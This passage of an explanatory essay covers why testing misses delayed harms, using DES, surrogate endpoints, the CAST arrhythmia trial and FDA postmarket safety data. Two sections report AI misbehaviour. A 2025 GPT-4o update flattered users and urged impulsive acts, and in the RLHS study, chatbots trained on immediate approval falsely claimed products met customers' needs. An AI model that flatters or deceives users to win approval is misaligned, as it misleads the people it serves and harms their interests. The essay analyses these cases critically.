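Upper bounds can also mislead people who use them in further calculations. Suppose a surgeon lists ten complications, has seen none of them in 300 patients, and adds up ten bounds of 1 percent to get 10 percent. Since none of the 300 patients had any of the ten complications, the bound on the risk of having at least one is still 1 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how this pessimism builds up and warns that it can make comparisons between treatments incoherent. A new operation with no complications in 30 patients has a bound of 10 percent, while an old one with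 none in 3,000 has a bound of 0.1 percent. That gap reflects only the number of patients, and the new operation may well be safer.

### Adding time

The rule of three assumes that the tester knows how every patient fared. When a harm takes years to appear, some of it is still invisible when the test ends. If p is the lifetime risk and F(T) is the share of all eventual cases that have appeared by time T after exposure, then

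expected cases = n × p × F(T)

The chance of seeing no case is about e^(−expected cases). If a test of n subjects finds none, the 95 percent upper bound on the lifetime risk is therefore about 3/(n × F(T)), where F(T) is the share of eventual cases that appear by the end of follow-up, T. If every case has appeared by then, a tester needs about 3,000 subjects to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm with a lifetime risk of 1 in 1,000. The tester needs 6,000 subjects if only half the cases have appeared and 30,000 if only a tenth have, and no number is enough if none have.

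In the 1953 Chicago trial, 840 women took DES, and Hoover and colleagues list 414 exposed daughters who were eligible for follow-up. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) puts the daughters' risk of clear cell cancer at 1 in 1,000 from birth to age 34. At that risk, researchers who followed all 414 to age 34 would expect 0.41 cases and have a 66 percent chance of seeing none. Hoover and colleagues report that only 338 daughters joined the follow-up that began in 1975, which raises the chance of seeing none to 71 percent. The risk could also be higher. At 0.3 percent, the top of the range Hoover and colleagues considered plausible, complete follow-up would still have had a 29 percent chance of finding no cases.

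Dieckmann's team ended its follow-up around the time of birth, when F(T) was zero. Hoover and colleagues list three more controlled trials from the 1950s, which also looked at pregnancy and newborn babies. Together the four trials treated 1,339 women, but the expected number of cancers observed in the daughters was still zero.

The FDA first approved DES for preventing miscarriage in 1947. In 1951 it concluded that the drug was safe in pregnancy and stopped requiring manufacturers to apply for approval before selling it for that use, according to the Institute of Medicine's *DES Case Study* (1994). The girls exposed under the 1947 approval were then about four at most. *Clear cell adenocarcinoma and the current status of DES-exposed females* (1981), which drew on an international registry of over 400 cases, reports that the youngest patient with a DES-related cancer was seven. If doctors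 had examined all of those girls in 1951, they would very probably have found no cancer.

The formula is more useful for explaining a past failure than for planning a test, because a tester can't calculate F(T) without knowing the latency of a harm that nobody has yet observed.

### When the harm also occurs without the product

Unless the harm hardly ever happens otherwise, the tester has to compare exposed people with unexposed ones, and the number needed depends on the background rate. By convention, researchers often choose a study large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups in which proportions p₁ and p₂ come to harm, the number of people needed in each group is then about

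7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a difference in averages, such as IQ scores, it is about 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)². The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, is 15 points for IQ. The table applies these formulas to three harms.

| Harm | Without exposure | With exposure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare disease doubles | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |
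| A common cancer rises by 27% | 6% | 7.6% | about 3,800 |
| Average IQ falls by 3 points | 100 | 97 | about 390 |

The middle row roughly matches breast cancer in the mothers who took DES. Titus-Ernstoff and colleagues found 63 cases among 826 treated mothers from the Chicago trial and 49 among 804 untreated mothers. After about 40 years, the trial's data were still compatible with anything from a 15 percent decrease in risk to a 78 percent increase. The increase became statistically clear only when they added a second group of mothers, which brought the totals to 3,844 treated and 3,716 untreated women.

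Detecting the IQ loss takes by far the smallest study, even though parents and doctors could not have noticed this kind of harm themselves. About 390 children in each group would be enough, but only if researchers tested their intelligence and the groups were otherwise alike. If the exposed children also came from poorer families, that difference alone could produce a gap of three points. Testing 39,000 children in each group would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

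For a rare disease, even a large control group may be of little help. Hoover and colleagues found clear cell cancer in four of 4,652 daughters exposed to DES and none of 1,926 unexposed ones. That comparison alone is consistent with DES having reduced the risk by more than half. By the rule of three, the unexposed women's risk could have been as high as 0.16 percent, and the exposed women's rate was only 0.09 percent. The comparison with national rates showed that the risk had increased, because four cases was 39 times the expected number, with a plausible range of 15 to 104 times.

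In smaller groups, chance can even make the exposed women look safer than the unexposed. A grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, gives an interim count for daughters from the Chicago trial. It lists one ovarian cancer among 344 exposed women, and one uterine and one cervical cancer among 302 unexposed women.

Even a very large sample can leave the size of a harm uncertain. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) compared women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors commonly prescribed DES, with women born earlier. For ages 40 to 44, its largest dataset covered 143 million woman-years (a woman-year is one woman observed for one year). There were 135 cases, compared with about 39 expected. But the disease was so rare in the older generation that the expected number was very uncertain, and the true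 ratio of observed to expected cases could have been anywhere from just below one to more than 28. The registries also did not record whose mothers had taken DES, so the study had to treat every woman born in those years as possibly exposed, which would tend to hide a real effect.

Yet the doctors in Boston had needed only eight patients to trace the cancer to DES. When Hoover presented the later results to the US National Cancer Advisory Board in 2011, his slides listed "alert clinicians" and "alert mothers" among the lessons of DES, along with systematic long-term surveillance of drugs already on sale.

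### The value of a clean result

None of these calculations gives the probability that a product is harmful. Bayes' rule does, but it needs a prior, which is an estimate of that probability before the test.

Imagine 1,000 new products, 100 of which carry a hidden harm, so the prior is 10 percent. A test that catches 20 percent of such harms, and never raises a false alarm, stops 20 of the harmful products. Of the 980 that pass, 80 are harmful, or 8.2 percent. Passing has therefore lowered the chance of hidden harm only from 10 percent to 8.2. A test that catches 95 percent leaves five harmful products among the 905 that pass, or about 0.6 percent. In general, if the prior is π and the test catches a share s of harms, the chance of harm after a clean result is

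π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

Following all the Chicago daughters to age 34 would have had about a 34 percent chance of revealing at least one case of the cancer. If someone had initially thought a cancer risk this large was 10 percent likely, a clean result at that age would have lowered their estimate to 6.8 percent. A clean result at birth should have left it at 10 percent.

False alarms make a pass even less informative. If the test that catches 20 percent of harmful products also fails 20 percent of safe ones, a pass is no evidence of safety, because harmful and safe products pass equally often.

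Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats can miss different harms. If five independent tests each catch 20 percent of harms, five clean results lower the chance of harm from 10 percent to 3.5 percent. But if all five miss the same harms, for example because they all stop at birth, the first clean result lowers the chance to 8.2 percent and the other four don't lower it further.

The probability of harm that remains after a clean result depends heavily on the prior. With the weaker test, a prior of 1 percent falls to 0.8 percent, while a prior of 50 percent falls only to 44 percent. Some statisticians prefer "noninformative" priors, which are meant to favour no particular answer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against relying on them when no event has yet occurred, because different ones can give conflicting advice. It recommends using all the available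 information and being "candid" rather than "conservative", since deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them to make decisions. That seems right for DES, because the early animal experiments gave researchers reason to start with a higher prior for harm than they would have for a vitamin.

### What the formulas assume

All these formulas apply only if somebody has named the harm, looked for it and been able to recognise it. This is the hardest condition to meet, and the children of the Chicago trial show why it matters. *Follow-up study of male and female offspring of DES-exposed mothers* (1977) reported no cancers in 229 exposed daughters in their mid-twenties. Even if all the cancers had already appeared, the upper bound on the daughters' risk would have been 1.3 percent, about 13 times the risk later established.

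But the doctors also examined the daughters with a colposcope, an instrument that magnifies the surface of the vagina and cervix. They found adenosis, the misplaced glandular tissue, in 66.8 percent of the exposed daughters and 3.6 percent of the controls. At that rate, examining three exposed daughters would have given a 96 percent chance of finding at least one with adenosis. Among the sons, a quarter of the 163 who were exposed had genital lesions such as cysts or small testes, compared with 6 percent of the 168 controls. The choice of endpoint mattered far more than the number of subjects for finding out that DES had affected the children.

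The rule of three also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. If all 300 patients take tablets from the same factory batch, the trial has tested only one batch, so it gives almost no information about a fault that spoils one batch in fifty. CFCs break this assumption completely, because individual refrigerators did not carry separate risks.

The bound also applies only to the average risk among people like those in the test, and some of them can have a much higher risk. Hoover and colleagues estimated that DES caused premature delivery in about 35 percent of the exposed daughters who gave birth, and in 53 percent of those with glandular changes in the vagina, which tend to indicate an earlier or larger dose.

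Finally, the calculations assume that nobody has kept trying until something passed. If a test catches 95 percent of harmful products and a company submits 20 versions of a harmful product, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent.

### Exposure during the wait

More people usually start using a product before its delayed harm appears. If use doubles every five years, it grows 16-fold over a 20-year latency. If it has always grown at that pace, 15 out of every 16 people ever exposed were exposed during those 20 years, before the first victim fell ill.

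DES did not follow this curve, because its use was already declining when Herbst and his colleagues published their discovery. Even so, the Institute of Medicine gives an estimate of 1.5 million exposed babies by 1971, including 30,000 in that year. Stopping prescriptions could not help those already exposed. About half of the 30,000 would have been girls, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000, about 15 of them would develop the cancer, with diagnoses most common around 1990.

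David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life, but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma. A long latency worsens it by delaying the information and giving the product more time to spread.

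The main criticism of the dilemma is that it presents technology as following a fixed path, from an early stage when nobody knows enough to a late stage when nobody can do much. Researchers who study the "social shaping" of technology, an approach that emerged in the 1980s, argue instead that people make choices throughout a technology's development that affect how it turns out. The historian Thomas Hughes took a position in between. In his theory of "technological momentum", society and technology influence each other, and the balance between them changes over time.

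The four products give the critics a good deal of support. Mating studies in animals were a known method before thalidomide went on sale, so some of the missing information was obtainable. The United States ended most use of CFCs in spray cans only four years after Molina and Rowland's warning, even though the chemicals had been in production for nearly half a century. Leaded gasoline fits the dilemma worst. By May 1925, scientists had warned of slow poisoning and the manufacturer had suspended sales. Stopping the fuel for good would never be easier, yet it went back on sale.

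## Early signals used in place of late outcomes

When the outcome that matters may take 20 years to appear, testers often predict it from an earlier measurement, which statisticians call a surrogate. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and education researchers use test scores as a surrogate for adult earnings. The Smiths, in Boston, similarly took their patients' hormone readings as a sign that DES was protecting pregnancies. A surrogate allows a much earlier decision, but the decision is sound only if the treatment changes the late outcome as the early measurement suggests.

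### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a good surrogate has to do. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains, he wanted a test for any effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for any effect on the true outcome as well. His main condition is that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received does not improve their forecast of the final outcome. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, then

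P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

A strong correlation between S and Y does not guarantee this. Suppose 1,000 people have survived heart attacks, half with badly damaged hearts and half with mildly damaged ones. In the first group, 80 percent have frequent extra heartbeats and 10 percent die within a year. In the second, 20 percent have frequent extra beats and 2 percent die. The damage causes the extra beats and raises the risk of death, but the beats themselves do not affect that risk. They still predict death quite well, since 8.4 percent of the patients with frequent extra beats die, compared with 3.6 percent of the others.

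Now suppose all 1,000 take a drug that removes the extra beats and does nothing else. They all look low-risk, but 6 percent of them die, as before. Prentice's criterion fails because patients without extra beats die at a rate of 6 percent on the drug and 3.6 percent off it.

The criterion also fails if the treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, for example if the drug damages the liver. In either case a treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement with a product but makes fewer people stay in the long run.

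*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a surrogate can meet the condition for one treatment and fail it for another. This makes it hard to justify a surrogate for a new treatment. Checking the condition directly requires the final outcomes of people who received that treatment, and testers who have those outcomes hardly need a surrogate.

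### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors had a plausible reason to treat extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical paper that retells the case, explains that a heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle, one of the heart's chambers, may then contract before it has filled, and these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives.

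The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by counting deaths. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. Patients first took a drug openly, so that the researchers could identify those whose extra beats it suppressed. The researchers then randomly assigned only these patients, who had all passed the surrogate test, to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

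The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many of the patients taking them had died. The table shows the deaths after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

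Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, called the difference in total deaths highly significant. It amounts to about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with 20 such patients would probably have blamed that death on the original heart attack. The harm took only months to appear, but doctors had lacked a comparison of deaths on the drugs with deaths on a placebo.

Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, reported from interim results that the drugs had increased deaths from arrhythmia 3.6-fold. The final figures give a 2.6-fold increase. Pratt and Moye found the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. The researchers then tested a third drug, moricizine, and tried to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).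 They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

In a much smaller trial, investigators saw such deaths and still reported a success. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, another drug for arrhythmia, to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. In the sixth week, they found severe arrhythmias in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could examine and 13 of the 34 placebo patients. But nine of the lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against arrhythmia and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Their surrogate was also flawed because they could measure it only in survivors, so a drug that killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias would have improved the results.

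*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths in CAST to scars and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. It argues that later guidelines went too far in warning against flecainide for patients with other kinds of heart disease, which the trial had not studied. This objection is reasonable because evidence of harm, like evidence of benefit, can be hard to apply to new patients.

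Philosophers usually cite CAST to show that statistical evidence from trials is better than reasoning about mechanisms. The philosopher Holman disagrees because he thinks the drug industry's financial interests distorted the evidence too badly for the case to show which kind is better. But the mechanism doctors relied on was at best incomplete. They knew that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, and only assumed that this would prevent deaths.

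### Combining several early measurements

Several early measurements are more likely than a single one to capture all the ways a treatment affects a late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines such measurements into a single forecast of the late outcome, using two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment and the participants' early results, but not their late ones. The second comes from older records of other people and includes both early and late results, but need not show who received any treatment.

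Suppose a city tries smaller school classes and wants to know how they will affect earnings at age 30. Older records show that, with the other score held constant, each extra point in maths goes with $200 more in yearly earnings and each extra point in reading with $100 more. In the experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by three points and reading scores by two. The forecast is then

3 × $200 + 2 × $100 = $800 a year

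The forecast depends on three assumptions:

- Treated and untreated pupils in the experiment must be alike apart from the treatment, after allowing for known differences. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early measurements must together meet Prentice's criterion, so smaller classes may affect earnings only through the two test scores.
- Pupils with the same scores and background must go on to the same average earnings in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

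They show that these two sets of data alone cannot reveal whether the assumptions hold.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Researchers there had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. Over the whole period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, Athey's team built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places. Using the first 18 months of employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit faded. An index based on only the first three months predicted 1.1 points, which was far too low.

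The method also worked in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which used early data to forecast an effect on 18-month revenue. After the first month, the forecasts were indistinguishable from the true effect. Both cases involved familiar kinds of treatment, and the researchers could check their forecasts because the late outcomes were already known.

Without the assumptions, the early data barely narrow the range of possible long-term effects. When Athey and colleagues dropped Prentice's criterion, the 18-month data from Riverside were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Comparability did not strictly hold either, since people in Riverside ended up with employment about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early results and background. The forecast was still good, but nobody could have known that in advance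 from the two datasets.

A treatment that works by a new route is particularly likely to break the method. Let W be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that

Y = a + bS + dW

The treatment's true effect on the late outcome Y is b times the change in the early signal S, plus d, the part of the effect that does not go through S. The index takes b from the older records and assumes that d is zero. For DES, d includes the cancers in the daughters. Records of earlier pregnancies could not have supplied d, because the women in them had not taken DES.

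The value of b can also change. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, a researcher uses clicks on an advertisement to predict purchases. Suppose that with informative advertisements, 10 percent of people who click buy the product, compared with 1 percent of people who don't click. A new clickbait advertisement raises the share of viewers who click from 2 percent to 6 percent, so the researcher predicts 0.36 more purchases per 100 viewers. But if the extra visitors clicked only out of curiosity, sales will not rise. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would probably reduce the error, but it would help less if the company tried thousands of advertisements and kept whichever scored best on both measures.

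### A GPT-4o update that users liked

Technology companies often use much simpler surrogates. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, the simplest method is to treat the short-run effect on some measure as the long-run effect, perhaps after multiplying it by a conversion factor.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot. The update turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's automated tests generally looked good. It released the update partly because the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests, which compare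 versions of a product by giving them to different groups, seemed to like it.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

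*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the model was already sycophantic when testers used it, and a test that scored flattery could have caught this before release. The harm was therefore mainly unmeasured, rather than delayed as the explanation suggests. Sycophancy may also do delayed harm, for example if people gradually become dependent on a chatbot that always agrees with them. OpenAI mentioned emotional over-reliance as a concern but reported no measurements of it.

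OpenAI's account is candid about the mistake, but OpenAI gives no figures from the tests and calls its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It suspects that several changes that each looked beneficial alone combined to produce the problem. The ratings could have contributed much as clicks did in the advertising example. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings are useful for judging an ordinary answer. But training that rewards a thumbs-up can also reward agreeing with the user, whether or not that helps. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release on testers' judgement even when the measured results looked good.

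### Rating advice before and after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of immediate approval in a controlled experiment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its responses. People who judge advice on the spot have to guess how well it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic. Liang and colleagues therefore modified RLHF by showing judges a simulated outcome before they judged the advice, and called this version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

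The main setting was an online shop. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared the chatbot's responses. In the RLHF version it compared them right after the conversation, while in the RLHS version it first learned more about the purchase, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

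When training used immediate judgements, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the RLHF chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three televisions had it. The RLHS chatbot correctly answered that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned them to one of the two kinds of chatbot. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scores up to 1, with a higher score the closer its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one.

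| | Trained on immediate approval (RLHF) | Trained on feedback after outcomes (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were indistinguishable, although customers of the RLHF chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing. This is good evidence that immediate approval can be a poor surrogate for benefit, and that training on it can make a model worse. But the experiment was fairly narrow. The 200 participants were not spending their own money on real products. They saw only ten scenarios between them, with answers generated in advance, so the result depends on far fewer separate pieces of advice than the number of participants might suggest. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers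 in a model).

Participants learned the outcome right after their decision, so the study involved no real delay. The RLHF judge lacked information that already existed. Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS works even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, because the chatbot cannot influence them and so gains nothing by misleading the judge. That removes an incentive to deceive, but the judge still doesn't learn about harms missing from the simulation. If doctors in 1950 had simulated the outcome of a DES pregnancy, they would have pictured a healthy baby and rated the treatment highly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long, complicated processes.

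### Doctors' unaided detection after AI assistance

Studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, come closer to a delayed harm. An AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors commonly judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. This rate is itself a surrogate for later cancers and deaths. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues note in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026) that higher rates are associated with fewer of both.

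AI assistance may weaken that link. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 examinations and reports a detection rate of 29.5 percent with AI and 27.3 percent without it. But the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors found no more advanced adenomas with AI than without it. Doctors who find more adenomas may prevent more cancers partly because they also find more of the advanced ones. If so, AI could raise the detection rate without preventing as many cancers as the same increase usually would.

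*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who had got used to working with AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The plausible range for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a decline remained after adjusting for other factors.

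Such a loss of skill takes time to develop, though apparently only a few months. A trial that always scores doctors with the AI switched on would not reveal the loss however long it ran, because it never measures their skill without help.

The Polish study was not randomised. The mix of patients examined without AI may have changed once AI was available, and the season or another trend could have affected the results. Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and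 27.2 percent afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed clearly from its starting rate.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the two studies tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations during the months when their unaided detection fell, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss, because its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

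Two other studies point away from lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, although doctors may improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better in their own examinations, but the study included only six doctors. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study followed patients to find out whether missed growths became cancers, which would take years.

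## How often late harms escape testing, and how often alarms are false

Thalidomide, DES, leaded gasoline and CFCs are famous because they caused harm, so they cannot show how often tested products do. Products that pass their tests and prove harmless rarely get written about. The European Environment Agency's case histories have the same limitation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the agency's second volume, notes that every case in the first volume was a missed harm. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

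If the four products were the only failures, testing would be working very well if 40,000 products had passed, but hardly at all if only 40 had. To calculate a failure rate, researchers need to list every product that passed a given kind of test in a given period, follow all of them, and count harms by a fixed rule. Prescription drugs come closest to allowing this, because a regulator approves each one on a known date and publishes later warnings.

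### Problems found after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, additions to boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on US drug labels) and safety communications, in which the FDA announces a new risk. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs, or 32 percent, had at least one such event. Among those drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

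These events included 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications but only three withdrawals, which is 1.4 percent of the drugs. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* lists the three. Bextra, an anti-inflammatory, and Zelnorm, for irritable bowel syndrome, carried risks to the heart and circulation, while the psoriasis drug Raptiva raised the risk of a rare and fatal brain infection. Earlier work by the same team found that most of the main trials behind drug approvals had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 people in which no one suffers a particular harm still cannot rule out that the harm affects one patient in 400.

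Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA typically grants based on a surrogate such as tumour size, had about 2.2 times as many events as other drugs. Relying on surrogates may have let more harms escape testing, but these drugs also tend to treat serious diseases, for which doctors accept harsher treatments.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, extended the count to 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The FDA had taken action on 130 of them, or 23.2 percent, over a median follow-up of 12.1 years. The share is lower than in the earlier study, although the median follow-up was about as long. The difference could reflect fewer problems with recent drugs, slower recognition of those problems, or differences in counting.

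Doernberg and colleagues examined whether a 2007 law, which let the FDA demand further studies and strengthened its monitoring, had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7 percent of drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4 percent of those approved after, a gap that could be due to chance. Among the drugs it acted on within five years, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. The faster action is consistent with the law having helped, but other things also changed in those years.

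### What the counts overstate and what they miss

A new boxed warning often describes a harm that doctors already knew about. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that these drugs received new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4 percent a year. Most upgraded a warning already on the label, typically one that had been there for more than three years. Boxed warnings about harms with no earlier warning on the label appeared at a rate of only 0.9 percent a year.

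The rate also depends heavily on what researchers count. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases and includes every safety-related change to a label. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* is similarly broad. The table compares them with the 560 drugs, for which AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* gives a breakdown by severity.

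| Drugs approved by the FDA | Number | Any action counted | Boxed warning | Safety withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new drugs, 2001–2019 | 560 | 23.2% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| Drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 | 214 | 69.2% | 14.5% (3.7% for the first time) | none |
| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | 69.2% | 11.5% | 3.8% |

One study found that 69 percent of drugs for rare diseases turned out to have safety problems, but that the FDA withdrew none of them. People could use this study to alarm the public or to reassure it, depending on which finding they quoted.

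The counts also miss harms that appear after the study ends. An 11.7-year follow-up of DES, starting from its 1947 approval for preventing miscarriage, would have ended in 1959, twelve years before Herbst and his colleagues linked the drug to cancer in exposed daughters. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20 percent chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. In that research, only half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

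A drug's harms can also stay hidden because few people take it. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as others to reach their first safety action. According to KFF Health News, the FDA relies on a mostly voluntary system for reporting side effects, and critics call the reports late and incomplete.

About one new drug in 70 left the American market for safety reasons, and about one in seven gained a boxed warning. By either measure, most tested drugs had no known serious late harm, though nobody can say how many harms remain unrecognised.

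The evidence for industrial chemicals is much weaker. Manufacturers don't run clinical trials of a solvent before selling it, and people absorb many chemicals at once without any record of which. There is no obvious equivalent of the FDA's list from which to calculate a rate. Hansen and Tickner mention that IARC, the cancer research agency, requires strong evidence to classify a substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, and had put only one substance in that category. Researchers had seldom established that a chemical doesn't cause cancer, which doesn't mean that all the others do.

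### Tests added since the 1960s

The four products reached the market under weaker rules than new drugs face now. The thalidomide disaster led to stricter drug laws in the United States in 1962, the European Economic Community in 1965 and Britain in 1968, according to the Society of Toxicology. Before that, toxicologists tested mainly for harms they already suspected. In 1966 the FDA laid the foundation for three standard sets of animal studies, covering fertility, malformations, and the time around and after birth. Companies must now test for harm to development in at least two species, because one species may be far less sensitive than another.

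Thalidomide harmed a group in which nobody had tested it, and these studies address that gap. The drug harmed more babies in Brazil in the 1990s, although the society says the disaster has not been repeated. Doctors there were using it to treat leprosy, and patients probably shared their tablets. Further testing would not have prevented this, because the drug's effects were already well known.

Long-term cancer studies, which usually dose rodents for about two years, address delayed harm. They help less with harms like that of DES, because a study that doses only adult animals can't show what happens to their daughters. Surveillance after approval covers many more people for much longer, so it can find both delayed and rare harms. In principle it can also find effects too small to see in one person, if somebody measures the right thing. A database of hospital admissions, for example, would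 not show a loss of three IQ points. None of these tests would have found the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer, because they look for harm only in the bodies of animals and people.

### A contraceptive injection and brain tumours

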